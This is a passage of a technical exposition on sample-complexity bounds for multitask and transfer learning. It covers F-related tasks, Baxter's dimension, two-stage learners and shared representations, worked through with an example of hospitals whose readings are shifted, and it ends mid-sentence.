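In one case, F is finite. Suppose that ten pairs of readings may have swapped columns in a hospital's records. Each pair is either swapped or not, so F has 2^10 = 1,024 members. Fix the inputs of an n-by-m table, and list the image of every cell under every transformation, |F|·nm points in all. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers h in H can label this list in at most (e·|F|·nm/v)^v ways, where v = VC(H). Once we know the labels that h gives to the list, the table depends only on which transformation each row uses, and there are |F|^n ways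 to choose those. If the family shatters the table, then taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

m ≤ log|F| + (v/n)·log(e·|F|·nm/v).

The second term shrinks as n grows relative to v, and with enough tasks d_fam(n) is at most 2·log|F|. In the example this bound is 20, and it no longer depends on VC(H). No general bound can be much lower, because a class of at most |F| members can shatter up to log|F| points (10 in the example), and d_fam(n) is never below the dimension of the largest class.

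"Enough tasks" is a demanding condition, though. For half-spaces with p = 1000, the inequality gives a limit of 18 with 2,002 hospitals. With ten hospitals it gives about 1,550, which is worse than the limit of 1,001 we have without any counting. Ben-David, Gehrke and Schuller state the condition on n differently in two theorems. Theorem 4.2 compares n with VC(H), Theorem 4.9 has another version, and the proof supports the one in Theorem 4.2.

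The other case allows infinitely many transformations but only K equivalence classes. Let d be the larger of 3 and d_max. Within one class, each row can get at most (em/d)^d labellings, and the rows are independent, so K classes produce at most K·(em/d)^(dn) tables. For a shattered table this gives

m ≤ (log K)/n + d·log(em/d),

which the 2002 paper simplifies to d_fam(n) ≤ (log K)/n + 4d·log d. The simplification is safe when n is at least (log K)/d, but it can fail when K is astronomically large and there are few tasks. As with the half-spaces, the tasks split the cost of finding the class between them, while each pays in full for finding its own classifier within it.

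Suppose doctors have listed a million plausible sets of weights, and each hospital needs its own threshold. Then log K is about 20 and d is 3. With ten hospitals, the simplified bound is 21, compared with 101 when the weights may be anything. The bound is still loose. With fixed weights, threshold rules can label m patients in only m + 1 ways, and using that count gives d_fam(10) ≤ 4 and d_fam(n) = 1 from 49 hospitals on. The 4d·log d term and the minimum of 3 for d add more to the simplified bound than the million candidates do.

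### A good average can hide a bad task

Baxter's theorem limits only the average error, so one hospital may still have a very high error, though not many can. If the average error is 5%, for instance, at most a quarter of the hospitals can have an error of 20% or more.

In general, no learner can avoid this. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks whose labels depend only on a small, shared set of k features out of p, where the learner doesn't know which features are in the set. Suppose n − 1 of the tasks depend on just one of the k features, and the remaining task depends on the other k − 1. The examples from the n − 1 tasks contain no information about those k − 1 features, so the remaining task needs as many examples as it would alone. Sharing still helps on average across tasks, because nearly all of them are easy.

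A learner can do better if it can take more examples from the tasks that go badly. In Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, tasks arrive one after another, and the learner keeps an estimate of the part they all share. For each new task, it uses a few examples to test whether this shared part can give a small excess error. If the test fails, it takes a larger sample and retrains jointly on the tasks that have failed so far. The joint training minimizes an average, as in Baxter's setting, but the guarantee covers every task. It requires that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, which is not the case for hospitals with different instruments. It also requires that the model can express the best predictor for each task and that the learner knows in advance the lowest achievable error on each task.

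The target hospital need not be one of the n tasks in the average. Baxter has a separate theorem for a new task drawn at random from the same population as the source tasks. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its condition on n requires at least 130,000 source tasks, even if the family is very simple. This theorem, too, bounds only an average, taken over the population. F-related tasks don't have to come from such a population, because the best error within a class is the same on all of them. Ben-David and Borbely use this equality to turn Baxter's average into a guarantee for one particular target.

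## The two-stage theorem: enough source examples, enough target examples

Ben-David and Borbely analyse a learner that works in two stages. The first stage uses only the source examples. For each equivalence class, the learner finds the member with the lowest training error at each of the n source hospitals separately, and averages these n errors. It keeps the class with the lowest average, written [h*], and discards the n classifiers used for the comparison. In the second stage, the learner uses only the target examples and picks the classifier in [h*] that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

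For the hospitals with unknown offsets, the first stage passes a single set of a thousand weights to the target hospital, where the second stage only has to place one threshold. The theorem bounds the number of examples but not the computing time. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the weights that make the fewest mistakes when labels are noisy, so the two stages describe what the learner has to find, not a practical algorithm.

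### The theorem

Suppose the n source tasks and the target task are F-related, F is a group and H is closed under F. Choose two tolerances, ε_T for the target stage and ε_S for the source stage, and a failure probability δ. If the target sample satisfies

m_T ≥ (64/ε_T²)·[2·d_max·ln(12/ε_T) + ln(8/δ)]

and the sample from each source task satisfies

m_S ≥ (88/ε_S²)·[2·d_fam(n)·ln(22/ε_S) + (1/n)·ln(8/δ)],

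then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess error on the target is at most 2(ε_T + ε_S). Excess error here still means the distance from the best classifier in the whole of H, so the learner loses little by searching only one class.

The first formula is the single-task one with d_max in place of VC(H), and the second is Baxter's bound for n tasks. Both contain ln(8/δ) instead of ln(4/δ) because each stage is allowed to fail with probability δ/2.

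Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, restate the theorem and its proof, but their version has two errors that affect calculations. Their last term has 1/2 where Baxter's has 1/n, which makes the source requirement a little too high. More seriously, they define d_fam(n) as d_max, the largest VC dimension of a single class. These agree only when there are many tasks. For half-spaces with p = 1000, ten source hospitals and ε_S = δ = 0.05, their formula gives about half a million examples per hospital, while the correct one gives 43 million.

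### The proof

Let e([h]) be the lowest true error that any member of [h] achieves on the target. For each of the n source tasks, the first stage finds the lowest training error that any member of [h] achieves, and ê([h]) is the average of these n errors. The learner wants a class with a low e([h]) but calculates ê([h]), so the proof has to connect the two.

Baxter's theorem gives uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, for every class and every choice of n classifiers from it, the average true error on the source tasks is within ε_S of the average training error, though the gap on a single task may be larger.

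The lemma about equal best errors turns this into a statement about the target. Within a class, every source hospital has the same lowest error e([h]) as the target, so the average of the n lowest source errors is also e([h]). The n classifiers from the first stage may still do poorly at some particular hospital, but this does no harm because the learner discards them.

The errors e([h]) and ê([h]) differ by at most ε_S. The n members of [h] with the lowest training errors on their tasks have average training error ê([h]). Their average true error is at least e([h]) and at most ê([h]) + ε_S, so e([h]) ≤ ê([h]) + ε_S. Conversely, the n members with the lowest true errors on their tasks have average true error e([h]), so their average training error is at most e([h]) + ε_S. The lowest training errors average no more than that, so ê([h]) ≤ e([h]) + ε_S.

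Let h# be the best classifier in H for the target, and [h#] its class. Then

e([h*]) ≤ ê([h*]) + ε_S ≤ ê([h#]) + ε_S ≤ e([h#]) + 2ε_S.

The middle step holds because the learner chose [h*] to minimize ê. Since e([h#]) is the lowest error in H, the chosen class contains a classifier whose excess error on the target is at most 2ε_S. The argument so far uses no target examples.

The second stage is ordinary single-task learning with [h*] as the hypothesis class. The VC dimension of [h*] is at most d_max, so with m_T examples the chosen classifier's error is within 2ε_T of the best in [h*] with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Adding the gaps from the two stages gives 2(ε_T + ε_S), and adding their failure probabilities gives δ.

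This last stage requires that the first stage not use the target examples, because the single-task theorem applies to a class fixed before the learner sees the sample. If the learner had also used the target examples to choose the weights, the proof would need uniform convergence on the target sample over every class the learner might have chosen, and the number of target examples required would again depend on VC(H).

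The argument supports a tighter bound than the result states, for two reasons. First, the target formula already includes the factor of two needed to guarantee an excess error of ε, so the second stage loses at most ε_T, not 2ε_T. Second, the first-stage inequality ê([h#]) ≤ e([h#]) + ε_S concerns n classifiers that don't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to prove it. With many millions of source examples, the amount by which ê([h#]) can exceed e([h#]) is far smaller than ε_S. With these corrections, the same two samples guarantee an excess error only slightly above ε_T + ε_S.

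### A thousand source hospitals

Take p = 1000 readings, n = 1000 source hospitals and ε_T = ε_S = δ = 0.05. For half-spaces under shifts, d_max = 1 and d_fam(1000) = 1 + 1000/1000 = 2. The target hospital needs

25,600 × (2·ln 240 + ln 160) ≈ 410,000 examples,

and each source hospital needs

35,200 × (4·ln 440 + 0.005) ≈ 857,000.

The theorem as stated then guarantees an excess error of at most 0.2. A single-task learner needs about 13.1 million examples for the same guarantee, 32 times as many as the target sample contains. But as shown above, these samples guarantee an excess error of about 0.1, for which the single-task formula requires 61.4 million examples, 150 times as many as the target hospital needs.

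The target requirement doesn't depend on p. If each patient had a million readings, the single-task requirement for an excess error of 0.2 would rise to 13 billion examples, but the target hospital would still need 410,000. Each source hospital would need more examples, about 430 million, because d_fam(1000) would be 1001.

Still, 410,000 patients is a lot for placing one threshold. The number is this large partly because the formula is loose. Substituting the exact number of labellings for threshold rules, m + 1, into the uniform convergence bound lowers the requirement to about 232,000. Most of the remaining excess comes from the bound's large constants, which also affect the single-task baseline.

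### Who supplies the labels

The thousand source hospitals together supply 857 million labelled examples, far more than the 61 million that the target hospital avoids collecting. Half of the 857 million go toward learning the source hospitals' own thresholds, which the target never uses. Using fewer source hospitals reduces the total, but only to about 430 million.

Better formulas would shrink these numbers, but no formula could guarantee that transfer reduces the total number of labels needed. F is a group, so it contains the transformation that changes nothing, and n + 1 tasks with identical distributions count as F-related. All the source and target examples then come from a single distribution. No learner can succeed on every collection of F-related tasks with fewer than the order of VC(H)/ε² examples in total, because it would then beat the lower limit for learning one task.

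Baxter shows that his dimension d_fam(n) is at least VC(H)/n, rounded down. To prove this, he takes a set of VC(H) points that H shatters, divides them evenly among the n rows of the table, and uses the same classifier in every row. The product n·d_fam(n) therefore never falls much below VC(H), and the total source sample grows with this product. Transfer lets other tasks supply most of the labels, which is valuable if those labels already exist or are cheap.

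The theorem does not require many source tasks and holds even for n = 1. In that case d_fam(1) = VC(H) = 1001, and the single source hospital has to provide about 429 million examples, but the target hospital still needs only 410,000. One large source is enough because every F-related task has the same best error in every class, so each task gives the same information about which class to choose. Baxter's theorem for a new task from the same population needs many source tasks because the learner has to learn about the population, whereas F-relatedness assumes the connection between tasks in advance. *Task Relatedness-Based Generalization Bounds for Meta Learning* also assumes a connection in advance, but it calls two tasks related if an invertible transformation connects them. It derives an error bound for the new task of order 1/√(mn), with n tasks and m examples each, so all mn source examples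 count toward the new task.

### What more source data cannot do

The formula for m_T contains neither n nor m_S. More source examples allow a smaller ε_S, which leaves room for a larger ε_T within the same overall guarantee, but the benefit soon levels off. If the theorem's 2(ε_T + ε_S) stays at 0.2 and the tolerances change from 0.05 each to ε_S = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.09, the target requirement falls from 410,000 examples to about 117,000, but each source hospital now has to supply 27 million. With unlimited source data, ε_T could approach 0.1 and the learner would know the right class exactly, but the target hospital would still need about 94,000 examples to find the right member of that class.

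This floor applies to the two-stage learner, and F-relatedness by itself might allow far fewer labeled target examples. If two hospitals differ by a shift, every patient's weighted sum moves by the same amount, and so does the average. Suppose the average weighted sum is 8 at a source hospital whose threshold is 10, and 13 at the target hospital. The shift is 5, so the target's threshold must be 15, and we can find it without any diagnoses from the target. The average over a hundred patients is usually within a fifth of a standard deviation of the true average. If the weighted sums follow a bell curve, a threshold misplaced by that much changes the label of at most 8% of patients.

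The shortcut uses every part of the assumption. If the target hospital also sees sicker patients, the average moves for a second reason and the threshold comes out wrong. The two-stage learner needs target labels, but it depends on much less of the assumption, because its proof uses F-relatedness only once, to show that the best errors within a class are equal.

### When there is a saving

The target hospital saves labels if d_max is small enough compared with VC(H), and the threshold depends on how tightly we bound the excess error. Under the theorem as stated, with ε_T = ε_S and an excess-error guarantee of 0.2, m_T is below the single-task requirement only if d_max is less than about a twenty-first of VC(H). Unlimited source data raises that limit to roughly a fifth. If we instead use the tighter estimate of excess error, about ε_T + ε_S, any d_max below VC(H) gives some saving once there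 is enough source data, though the saving may be too small to matter.

Half-spaces under shifts pass any of these tests. Boxes under shifts, with p = 1000, have d_max = 1500 against a VC dimension of 2000. With tolerances of 0.05, the theorem then requires 421 million target examples, about sixteen times the 26 million the hospital would need to learn the box from the target alone with the same stated guarantee. The tighter accounting, with ε_S = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.19, requires 22 million, about 4 million fewer than learning from the target alone. But each source hospital would have to supply at least 20 billion examples, more than the number of people alive.

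If F contains all shifts and rotations, half-spaces get no saving under any accounting, because d_max equals VC(H).

If d_fam(n) is much smaller than VC(H), each source hospital needs far fewer examples than it would to learn on its own. A thousand hospitals with 857,000 examples each can do together what one hospital could do only with 429 million. The hospitals may therefore have enough source data together even though no single one does.

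The theorem guarantees nothing below these sample sizes, but transfer may still work there. The sample sizes are sufficient conditions, and nobody has shown that this learner needs anything close to them. A target hospital that already has more examples than the single-task formula requires has no reason to use the theorem, since it can get the same guarantee without assuming anything about other hospitals.

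### Tasks that arrive one after another

So far all source data were available at once. Benavides-Prado and Riddle consider continual learning, in which a learner meets tasks in sequence, for example as hospitals join a network one at a time, and should ideally improve with each task. They distinguish forward transfer, from earlier tasks to a new one, from backward transfer, which uses a new task to improve the classifier for an old one.

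Forward transfer is the two-stage theorem with the earlier tasks as sources. To see what a longer sequence adds, suppose each hospital contributes 857,000 examples when it joins, and solve the source formula for ε_S:

| Hospitals so far | 1 + p/n | ε_S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.038 |

After one hospital the guarantee is nearly useless, and a new hospital would do better to wait or find a larger source. The hundredth and thousandth hospitals benefit a good deal. Beyond that the gain is slight, because ε_S can't fall below 0.036 unless each hospital contributes more examples. The weights alone are enough to serve a new hospital, but choosing the class again means comparing training errors on all the earlier hospitals. The learner therefore has to keep the old data, or at least some way to calculate how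 well any set of weights would have done at each one.

For longer sequences, the paper bounds the target error after n + z tasks by the error after n tasks plus ε_n + ε_{n+z}, where each ε is the source tolerance at that point. Benavides-Prado and Riddle take this as evidence that later tasks benefit more, but the inequality only limits how much worse the learner can become. From 100 to 1,000 hospitals in the table, it allows the error to rise by 0.16.

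Its proof also has a gap. It assumes that the lowest average training error over n + z tasks is no higher than the lowest over the first n. If anything, the error over more tasks is typically higher, because a single class then has to fit the new samples as well as the first n. The lowest average over n + 1 tasks is never below the mean of the n + 1 minima found by leaving out each task in turn.

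A shorter argument repairs the result. By the first half of the two-stage proof, the class chosen after n + z tasks contains a classifier whose error is at most 2ε_{n+z} above that of the best classifier in H, and therefore at most 2ε_{n+z} above that of any classifier in the earlier class. This bound is better than the original when ε shrinks along the sequence.

For backward transfer, the learner chooses a class by its total training error on the old and new tasks, then picks a classifier for the old task from that class. With two tasks, the 1/2 in the paper's source formula is correct. For half-spaces d_fam(2) = 501, so the new task has to supply about 215 million examples at a tolerance of 0.05. The paper requires only 410,000 from the old task, the number needed to place a threshold. But Baxter's theorem needs the larger sample from each task, and the old task's examples are used in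 both stages, which the proof of the second stage doesn't allow. Holding back fresh examples of the old task for the second stage would fix the reuse, but the old task's sample would still be too small for Baxter's theorem.

The paper's final theorem combines forward and backward transfer over a whole sequence of tasks. For the i-th of n tasks, the error with transfer may exceed the error without it by up to (i − 1) times the forward tolerance plus (n − i) times the backward tolerance. If both tolerances are 0.2, as in the example with a thousand hospitals, the permitted excess reaches 100% with six tasks. This excess is an upper limit on the harm from transfer, so the guarantee weakens as it grows, although Benavides-Prado and Riddle interpret the growing gap as a growing benefit of transfer.

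They also ran a small experiment with four functions of one variable: −3x + 10, −3x − 5, −6x − 12 and x². A neural network with one hidden layer of ten units learned each function from 30 noisy examples, a quarter of them held out for testing. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for. The network scored 0.874 on the second function alone and 0.892 after training on the first, a gain of about one standard deviation across the ten repetitions. Backward transfer, from the second function to the first, raised the score more, from 0.846 to 0.961, although the paper's theory predicts a smaller benefit in that direction.

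Transfer between a straight line and the parabola lowered the score in both directions. The parabola's score fell from 0.78 to 0.43 after training on the first line, and the line's fell from 0.85 to 0.70 after training on the parabola. The three lines are related in roughly the theory's sense, because shifting the input of the first by 5 gives the second, and doubling and shifting it gives the third. The match is only rough because the inputs lie between 0 and 10 in every task and aren't shifted or rescaled with the function. No shift or rescaling of the input turns a line into a parabola. These results can't test the bounds, because they use 30 examples and the bounds require at least hundreds of thousands.

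## Tasks that share a representation

Tasks can have a lot in common even when no transformation of the inputs turns one into another. Suppose each hospital wants to predict a different disease from the same thousand readings, and all the diseases depend on the readings only through the same ten scores, perhaps including one for kidney function and one for inflammation. Nobody knows the formulas for the scores, and the weights on the scores differ from disease to disease. Shifting the readings doesn't turn one disease's task into another's. But if the other hospitals' data were enough to work out the ten formulas, the next hospital would only have to learn the weights for its own disease, which is a much easier problem.

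A representation r is a function that turns an input into a list of k numbers, here the ten scores. A head g turns that list into a label. The classifier for a task is g∘r, with the same r for all tasks and a separate g for each. People often reuse neural networks this way, keeping all layers of a trained network except the last and fitting a new last layer to the new task.

### Two stages again

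Each representation r defines a class of classifiers, the set of all g∘r for the permitted heads g. The two-stage learner can use these classes in place of the equivalence classes, choosing a representation with the source examples and then a head with the target examples.

If the heads are half-spaces on k numbers, the class for a fixed representation has VC dimension at most k + 1. With ten scores, this bound is 11, however many readings go into them. Replacing 1001 with 11 in the single-task formula reduces the number of target examples from 61.4 million to about 702,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The hospitals with unknown offsets are an example with k = 1, where the representation is the single score w·x and each head is a threshold.

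The proof for F-related tasks does not apply here because it requires the lowest error within a class to be the same on every task. Ten scores may predict one disease almost perfectly and another hardly better than chance, so a low average error on the source tasks does not guarantee a low error on the target without a further assumption. One such assumption is that the target comes from the same population of tasks as the sources. Another is task diversity, which means that the source tasks together use every part of the representation that the target may need.

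### The transfer VC dimension

Galanti, Wolf and Hazan, in *A Theoretical Framework for Deep Transfer Learning*, define a dimension for what remains to be learned after the first stage. In their face recognition example, a network trained on photographs of 4,030 people learns a representation that also works for people who weren't in those photographs.

A narrowing algorithm takes the source data and returns a hypothesis class. The transfer VC dimension of a problem is at most v if some narrowing algorithm succeeds for every ε and δ. To succeed, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a class that has VC dimension at most v and contains a classifier whose target error is within ε of the best in H. It may use any number of source tasks and examples per task, provided these numbers depend only on ε and δ. Unlike the ordinary VC dimension of H, the transfer VC dimension also depends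 on what an algorithm can learn from the source tasks. The first stage of the two-stage learner is a narrowing algorithm, so the transfer VC dimension of F-related tasks is at most d_max.

Galanti and colleagues show that a learner that first narrows its class of classifiers and then minimizes training error on the target needs at least on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε target examples, and at most on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε². The lower bound applies when the narrowing algorithm finds exactly the right class, and the upper bound when the class it finds is only close. The upper bound can probably be improved, because their model assumes that a perfect classifier for the target exists, so the narrowed class contains a classifier with error at most about ε. The rate that Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy found for problems between the realizable and agnostic cases then gives a sample size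 of order v/ε, though a learner that simply minimizes training error may need an extra logarithmic factor.

In a model of binary classification studied by Galanti and colleagues, source tasks can't make a class learnable if it isn't learnable from target examples alone. An adversary picks the correct classifier of each task, and the input distributions come at random from a common population. All the classifiers must come from one class in the family, and no source task may have the same classifier as the target. Without the second rule, a learner could use the target data as its source data, so any transfer algorithm would also be an algorithm for learning a single task. They prove that transfer works for some finite number of examples if and only if the VC dimension of H is finite, which is also the condition for learning the target alone.

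If the VC dimension of H is finite, the narrowing algorithm can return H, so transfer works. For the converse, suppose there are source labels and a large set of target points such that, however we label the target points, some class in the family fits both. The source labels then contain no information about the target labels. By the argument about shattered sets, if the target labels are coin flips and there are at least twice as many target points as examples from all tasks together, the learner's average error is at least 25%. So if transfer works, such sets can't be arbitrarily large, which implies that the VC dimension is finite.

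In binary classification, transfer can reduce the number of examples needed, but it can't turn an infinite requirement into a finite one if an adversary chooses the tasks. It sometimes can if the tasks are drawn at random from a population, or in regression, where the outputs are numbers. For random tasks in binary classification, Galanti and colleagues construct a class H with infinite VC dimension and an algorithm that uses the source data to narrow H, always returning a class with finite VC dimension. The classes it can return have no common upper limit on their dimension, so we can't state how many target examples are needed before seeing the source data. If there were a common limit, we could draw all the source data from the target's own distribution and learn H, which is impossible because its VC dimension is infinite.

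The paper also has an example in which transfer does help. Each classifier in H gives the label 1 to the points of a disk centered at the origin in three-dimensional space, and each class in the family contains all such disks on one plane. Disks on the same plane are nested, so each class has VC dimension 1, while H has VC dimension 2. The source tasks only have to reveal the plane. An adversary can prevent this by choosing source disks with radius below 1 when all inputs are at least 1 away from the origin. All source labels are then 0, and the plane remains unknown, although the target disk may have radius 2. Such uninformative source labels do no harm if the source and target radii are drawn at random from one population. When nearly all source examples have the label 0, the target examples probably do too, and a tiny disk on any plane makes few mistakes. The transfer VC dimension in this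 random model is 1.

### The joint dimension of representation and heads

The first stage has to find the representation. The number of source examples this takes depends on D, the VC dimension of the joint class, whose members each consist of one representation and n heads. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that a total of order D/ε² examples is enough to learn all n tasks with low average error. If perfect classifiers exist, a total of order D·ln(1/ε)/ε is enough.

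They also prove that if the total number of examples is at most D/4, no algorithm can guarantee an average error of at most 1/8 with probability 7/8, even if every task has a perfect classifier. This result covers only an error of 1/8, but Baxter's lower limit for noisy labels supplies the factor 1/ε². Together the two results show that the VC bound for learning several tasks with a shared representation is tight in the worst case, up to constants and a logarithm. A guarantee that needs fewer examples has to assume something more about the data.

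Sharing a linear representation does not help when there are no more tasks than scores. Let r(x) = Bx, where B is a table of weights with k rows and p columns, and let the heads be half-spaces on the k scores. If n is at most k, D is exactly n(p + 1), the same as for n unrelated half-spaces. Each task can have its own row of B, so sharing the representation doesn't restrict the tasks. For example, assuming ten common scores does not lower D for ten hospitals with ten different diseases.

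If n is larger than k, D is of order pk + kn. The pk term comes from the representation, which all tasks share, and the kn term comes from the heads. To prove the upper bound, Aliakbarpour and colleagues write each label as the sign of a polynomial in the entries of B and the head weights. A 1968 theorem of Warren limits how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce, which gives D ≤ 8(pk + kn + n).

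A construction gives a lower bound. Each of the first k tasks gets p + 1 points in general position. These points can be labelled in every way, because each task can use its own row of B to define its half-space. Each remaining task gets k + 1 points. The first k tasks have finitely many labellings, and each labelling needs only one B, so we can choose the remaining tasks' points so that none of these Bs maps them to a degenerate position. Half-spaces on the k scores can then label them in every way. In total, k(p + 1) + (n − k)(k + 1) = pk + kn + n − k² points can be labelled in every way.

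For p = 1000 and k = 10, this lower limit compares with separate learning as follows:

| Source tasks n | Unrelated half-spaces, n(p + 1) | Joint dimension, at least | The same per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,010 | 10,010 | 1001 |
| 100 | 100,100 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 20,900 | 20.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,010,000 | 119,900 | 12 |

With a thousand tasks, the joint dimension is between about 20,000 and 168,000, compared with a million without sharing, so sharing reduces it by a factor of between six and 48. Replacing d_fam(n) in Baxter's formula with the joint dimension divided by n gives between 2 million and 16 million examples per source task for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, compared with 95 million for a single task.

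### Learning the representation from k + 2 examples per task

The lower limit above applies to learners that must return a good classifier for every source task. Learning only the representation can take far fewer examples per task, as in the threshold example, where two patients per hospital were enough. For half-space heads on k scores, Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that k + 2 examples per task are enough.

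With k + 1 examples per task, learning is impossible. Unless the points lie in a degenerate position, some half-space on the k scores fits any labels, so every representation looks perfect. With k + 2 examples, half-spaces can't fit some labellings. This gives a very weak signal for telling representations apart, and it helps only if the tasks have perfect classifiers under the right representation.

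The learner takes k + 2 examples from each source task, which is twelve per disease in the example with ten scores. For a candidate representation, it computes the scores of these examples and counts the tasks for which no head fits all the labels. The true representation has a count of zero, and the learner picks a representation that also has a count of zero.

A bad representation can't be expected to have a count of zero as well, because each small data set has some chance of exposing it. Suppose that, on some task, even the best head for this representation has error e. In a larger sample of N examples from that task, with N of order (k/e)·ln(1/e), the probability that no head fits all N is at least one half. Paul Kirchberger's 1903 theorem shows that if no half-space in k dimensions fits a set of labelled points, then some k + 2 of those points can't be fitted by a half-space either.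 When no head fits all N examples, k + 2 of them picked at random therefore form such a group with probability at least 1/C(N, k + 2). Since a random choice from a random sample is also a random sample, each data set of k + 2 examples exposes the bad representation with probability at least of order (e/ln(1/e))^(k+2), up to a constant inside the brackets.

This probability is tiny, but the learner can make up for it with more tasks. Each small data set now acts like a single example, and each representation acts like a classifier that outputs 1 if some head fits the data set and 0 if none does. The VC dimension of these classifiers is at most of order pk², so ordinary single-task theory applies, with tasks in the role of examples. The number of tasks that is enough is

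n = pk²·(C·ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2),

up to a constant factor, where C is another constant.

With p = 1000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10²¹ tasks if C = 1, and the C from the proof is much larger. With two scores instead of ten, it is still about a billion. Collecting twelve labelled examples for each of 10²¹ tasks is impossible in practice, so the theorem mainly shows where the limit is. For other kinds of head, the number of examples per task depends on how many points it takes to prove that no head fits, which can be much larger or much smaller than the VC dimension of the heads.

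Learning the representation in this way doesn't produce a good classifier for any source task, because finding a good head for a task takes at least on the order of k/ε examples from that task. Even after learning the representation, the learner needs on the order of k/ε² target examples to choose the target's head, however many source tasks it has seen.

### Fewer tasks with more examples each

Larger source samples reduce the number of tasks needed, and Aliakbarpour and colleagues give several combinations of sample size and task count. The table below shows them for p = 1000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1. All constants are set to 1, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

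| Labels | What the learner keeps | Examples per source task | Source tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | One representation | 12 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Perfect | One representation | 230 | 53 million |
| Noisy | One representation | 1,230 | 2.8 billion |
| Noisy | All source data | 2,300 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the learner stores the data from all n source tasks instead of choosing a representation in advance. When the target examples arrive, it inserts them at a random position among the source data sets, learns all n + 1 tasks together, and keeps only the classifier for the target.

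If all tasks come from the same population and the target's position among them is random, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the target from the other tasks. Its expected error on the target therefore equals its expected average error over all n + 1 tasks, so a guarantee about the average also applies to the target. The joint dimension per task, which determines the number of examples needed per task, is of order k once n is at least p.

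This takes about two million source examples in the table, while the other rows take at least twelve billion. Constants are unlikely to make up a difference that large. However, every new task requires the old data and another round of joint training. Aliakbarpour and colleagues leave open whether a learner that returns a single representation could succeed with equally few examples.

### Bounds that don't use the VC dimension

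The VC dimension does not depend on where the inputs lie. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) replaces it with a Gaussian average. To calculate it, one draws a random number from a bell curve for each score of each source example and finds the representation whose scores best match these numbers. The Gaussian average is the expected quality of the best match. A class of representations that can match noise well can also overfit, and how well it matches depends on the inputs in the sample.

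For linear representations, with a head whose weights form a vector of length at most b, they bound the excess loss on a new task from the same population by

√(2π)·b·(k·√(V/n) + √(k·v/m)) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/n).

Here m is the number of examples per task, the same for the sources and the new task. V is essentially the average squared length of an input, and v is the largest average square along any single direction. The loss is a smoothed version of the error that also penalizes correct predictions made by a small margin. The input dimension p doesn't appear, so the bound holds even for inputs with infinitely many coordinates. The first term comes from learning the representation and vanishes as the number of tasks grows, while the second comes from learning the head and shrinks only as m grows.

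If the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere of radius 1, V is 1 and v is 1/p. With many tasks the bound is then close to b·√(k/(pm)), up to a constant, whereas the usual bound for a single task is of order b/√m. For p = 1000 and k = 10, the first is a tenth of the second. More readings don't make learning easier, though, because the weights have to grow in proportion to √p to keep the loss low. Once that growth is included, the bound shows that high-dimensional inputs no longer make it larger when there are enough source tasks.

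Maurer and colleagues compare their guarantee with a lower bound on the error of learning half-spaces separately. The bound applies to algorithms that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, when the number of examples m is smaller than the input dimension p. With p = 1000 and m = 100, such an algorithm mislabels at least 28% of inputs, with probability 95%. The shared representation should do much better here, since each head needs only ten weights.

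However, the guarantee can't confirm this. With unlimited source tasks, the upper bound for k = 10 and m = 100 is above 100%. (The paper's final formula omits a factor of √2, which I have restored in these figures.) For k = 10, the upper bound falls below the lower limit only if p is greater than about 165,000 and each task has tens of thousands of examples. The comparison therefore proves an advantage for very high-dimensional inputs, but not for the hospital with a thousand readings.

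Maurer and colleagues' method removes a logarithmic factor from Baxter's bounds, but they point out a drawback. When perfect classifiers exist, Baxter's method easily gives an error that shrinks almost like 1/m. Their method gives an error that shrinks like 1/√m, and improving that rate would be harder.

### How often a sequence of tasks forces retraining

If tasks arrive one at a time, a learner may have to use a representation before it has seen enough tasks to get it right. Wang and colleagues' learner tests its current representation on each new task and retrains only if the test fails. The number of examples it needs therefore depends on how many times the test can fail, which they bound using a quantity they introduce, the task-eluder dimension.

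The task-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which, for every task, some wrong representation does well on all the earlier tasks but fails on that one. For linear representations, the dimension is at most of order k·ln(1/ε), because each failure rules out roughly one more direction and there are only k directions to find.

Learning the whole sequence of n tasks, with a small excess loss guaranteed on each, then takes on the order of (kn + pk³)/ε² examples, up to logarithms. The joint dimension for learning all tasks at once is of order pk + kn, so learning the representation takes k² times as many examples in the sequential setting. One reason is that joint training controls only the average loss. To keep the excess loss on each of about k difficult tasks below ε, the learner has to push their average below ε/k, which takes k² times as many examples because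 the number needed grows with the inverse square of the error.

With p = 1000, k = 10 and a thousand tasks, the guarantee requires about 1.01 million/ε² examples in total, compared with about 1 million/ε² for learning each task separately. So if we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee improves on separate learning only beyond about a thousand tasks. With 100,000 tasks, it requires about one-fiftieth as many examples as separate learning.

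Wang and colleagues also tested the learner on simulated data with ten inputs, fifty tasks and noisy labels. It trained its representation 3 times with three scores and about 5 times with five. With eight scores, it did so 8 times at low and medium noise but only about 5 times at high noise. These counts include the first task, and the learner achieved them with smaller samples than the theorem requires.

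### Exact rates for linear representations

Stronger assumptions about the data give much sharper results. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) considers tasks in which the output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weight vectors of all tasks lie in a common k-dimensional subspace. It examines how precisely the source tasks determine this subspace.

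The answer depends on the direction that the tasks use least. For each direction in the subspace, take the average over all tasks of the squared component of the weight vector along it, and let λ be the smallest of these averages. If the weight vectors have length 1 and spread evenly over ten directions, λ is 1/10. The squared error of the best estimate of the subspace is then of order

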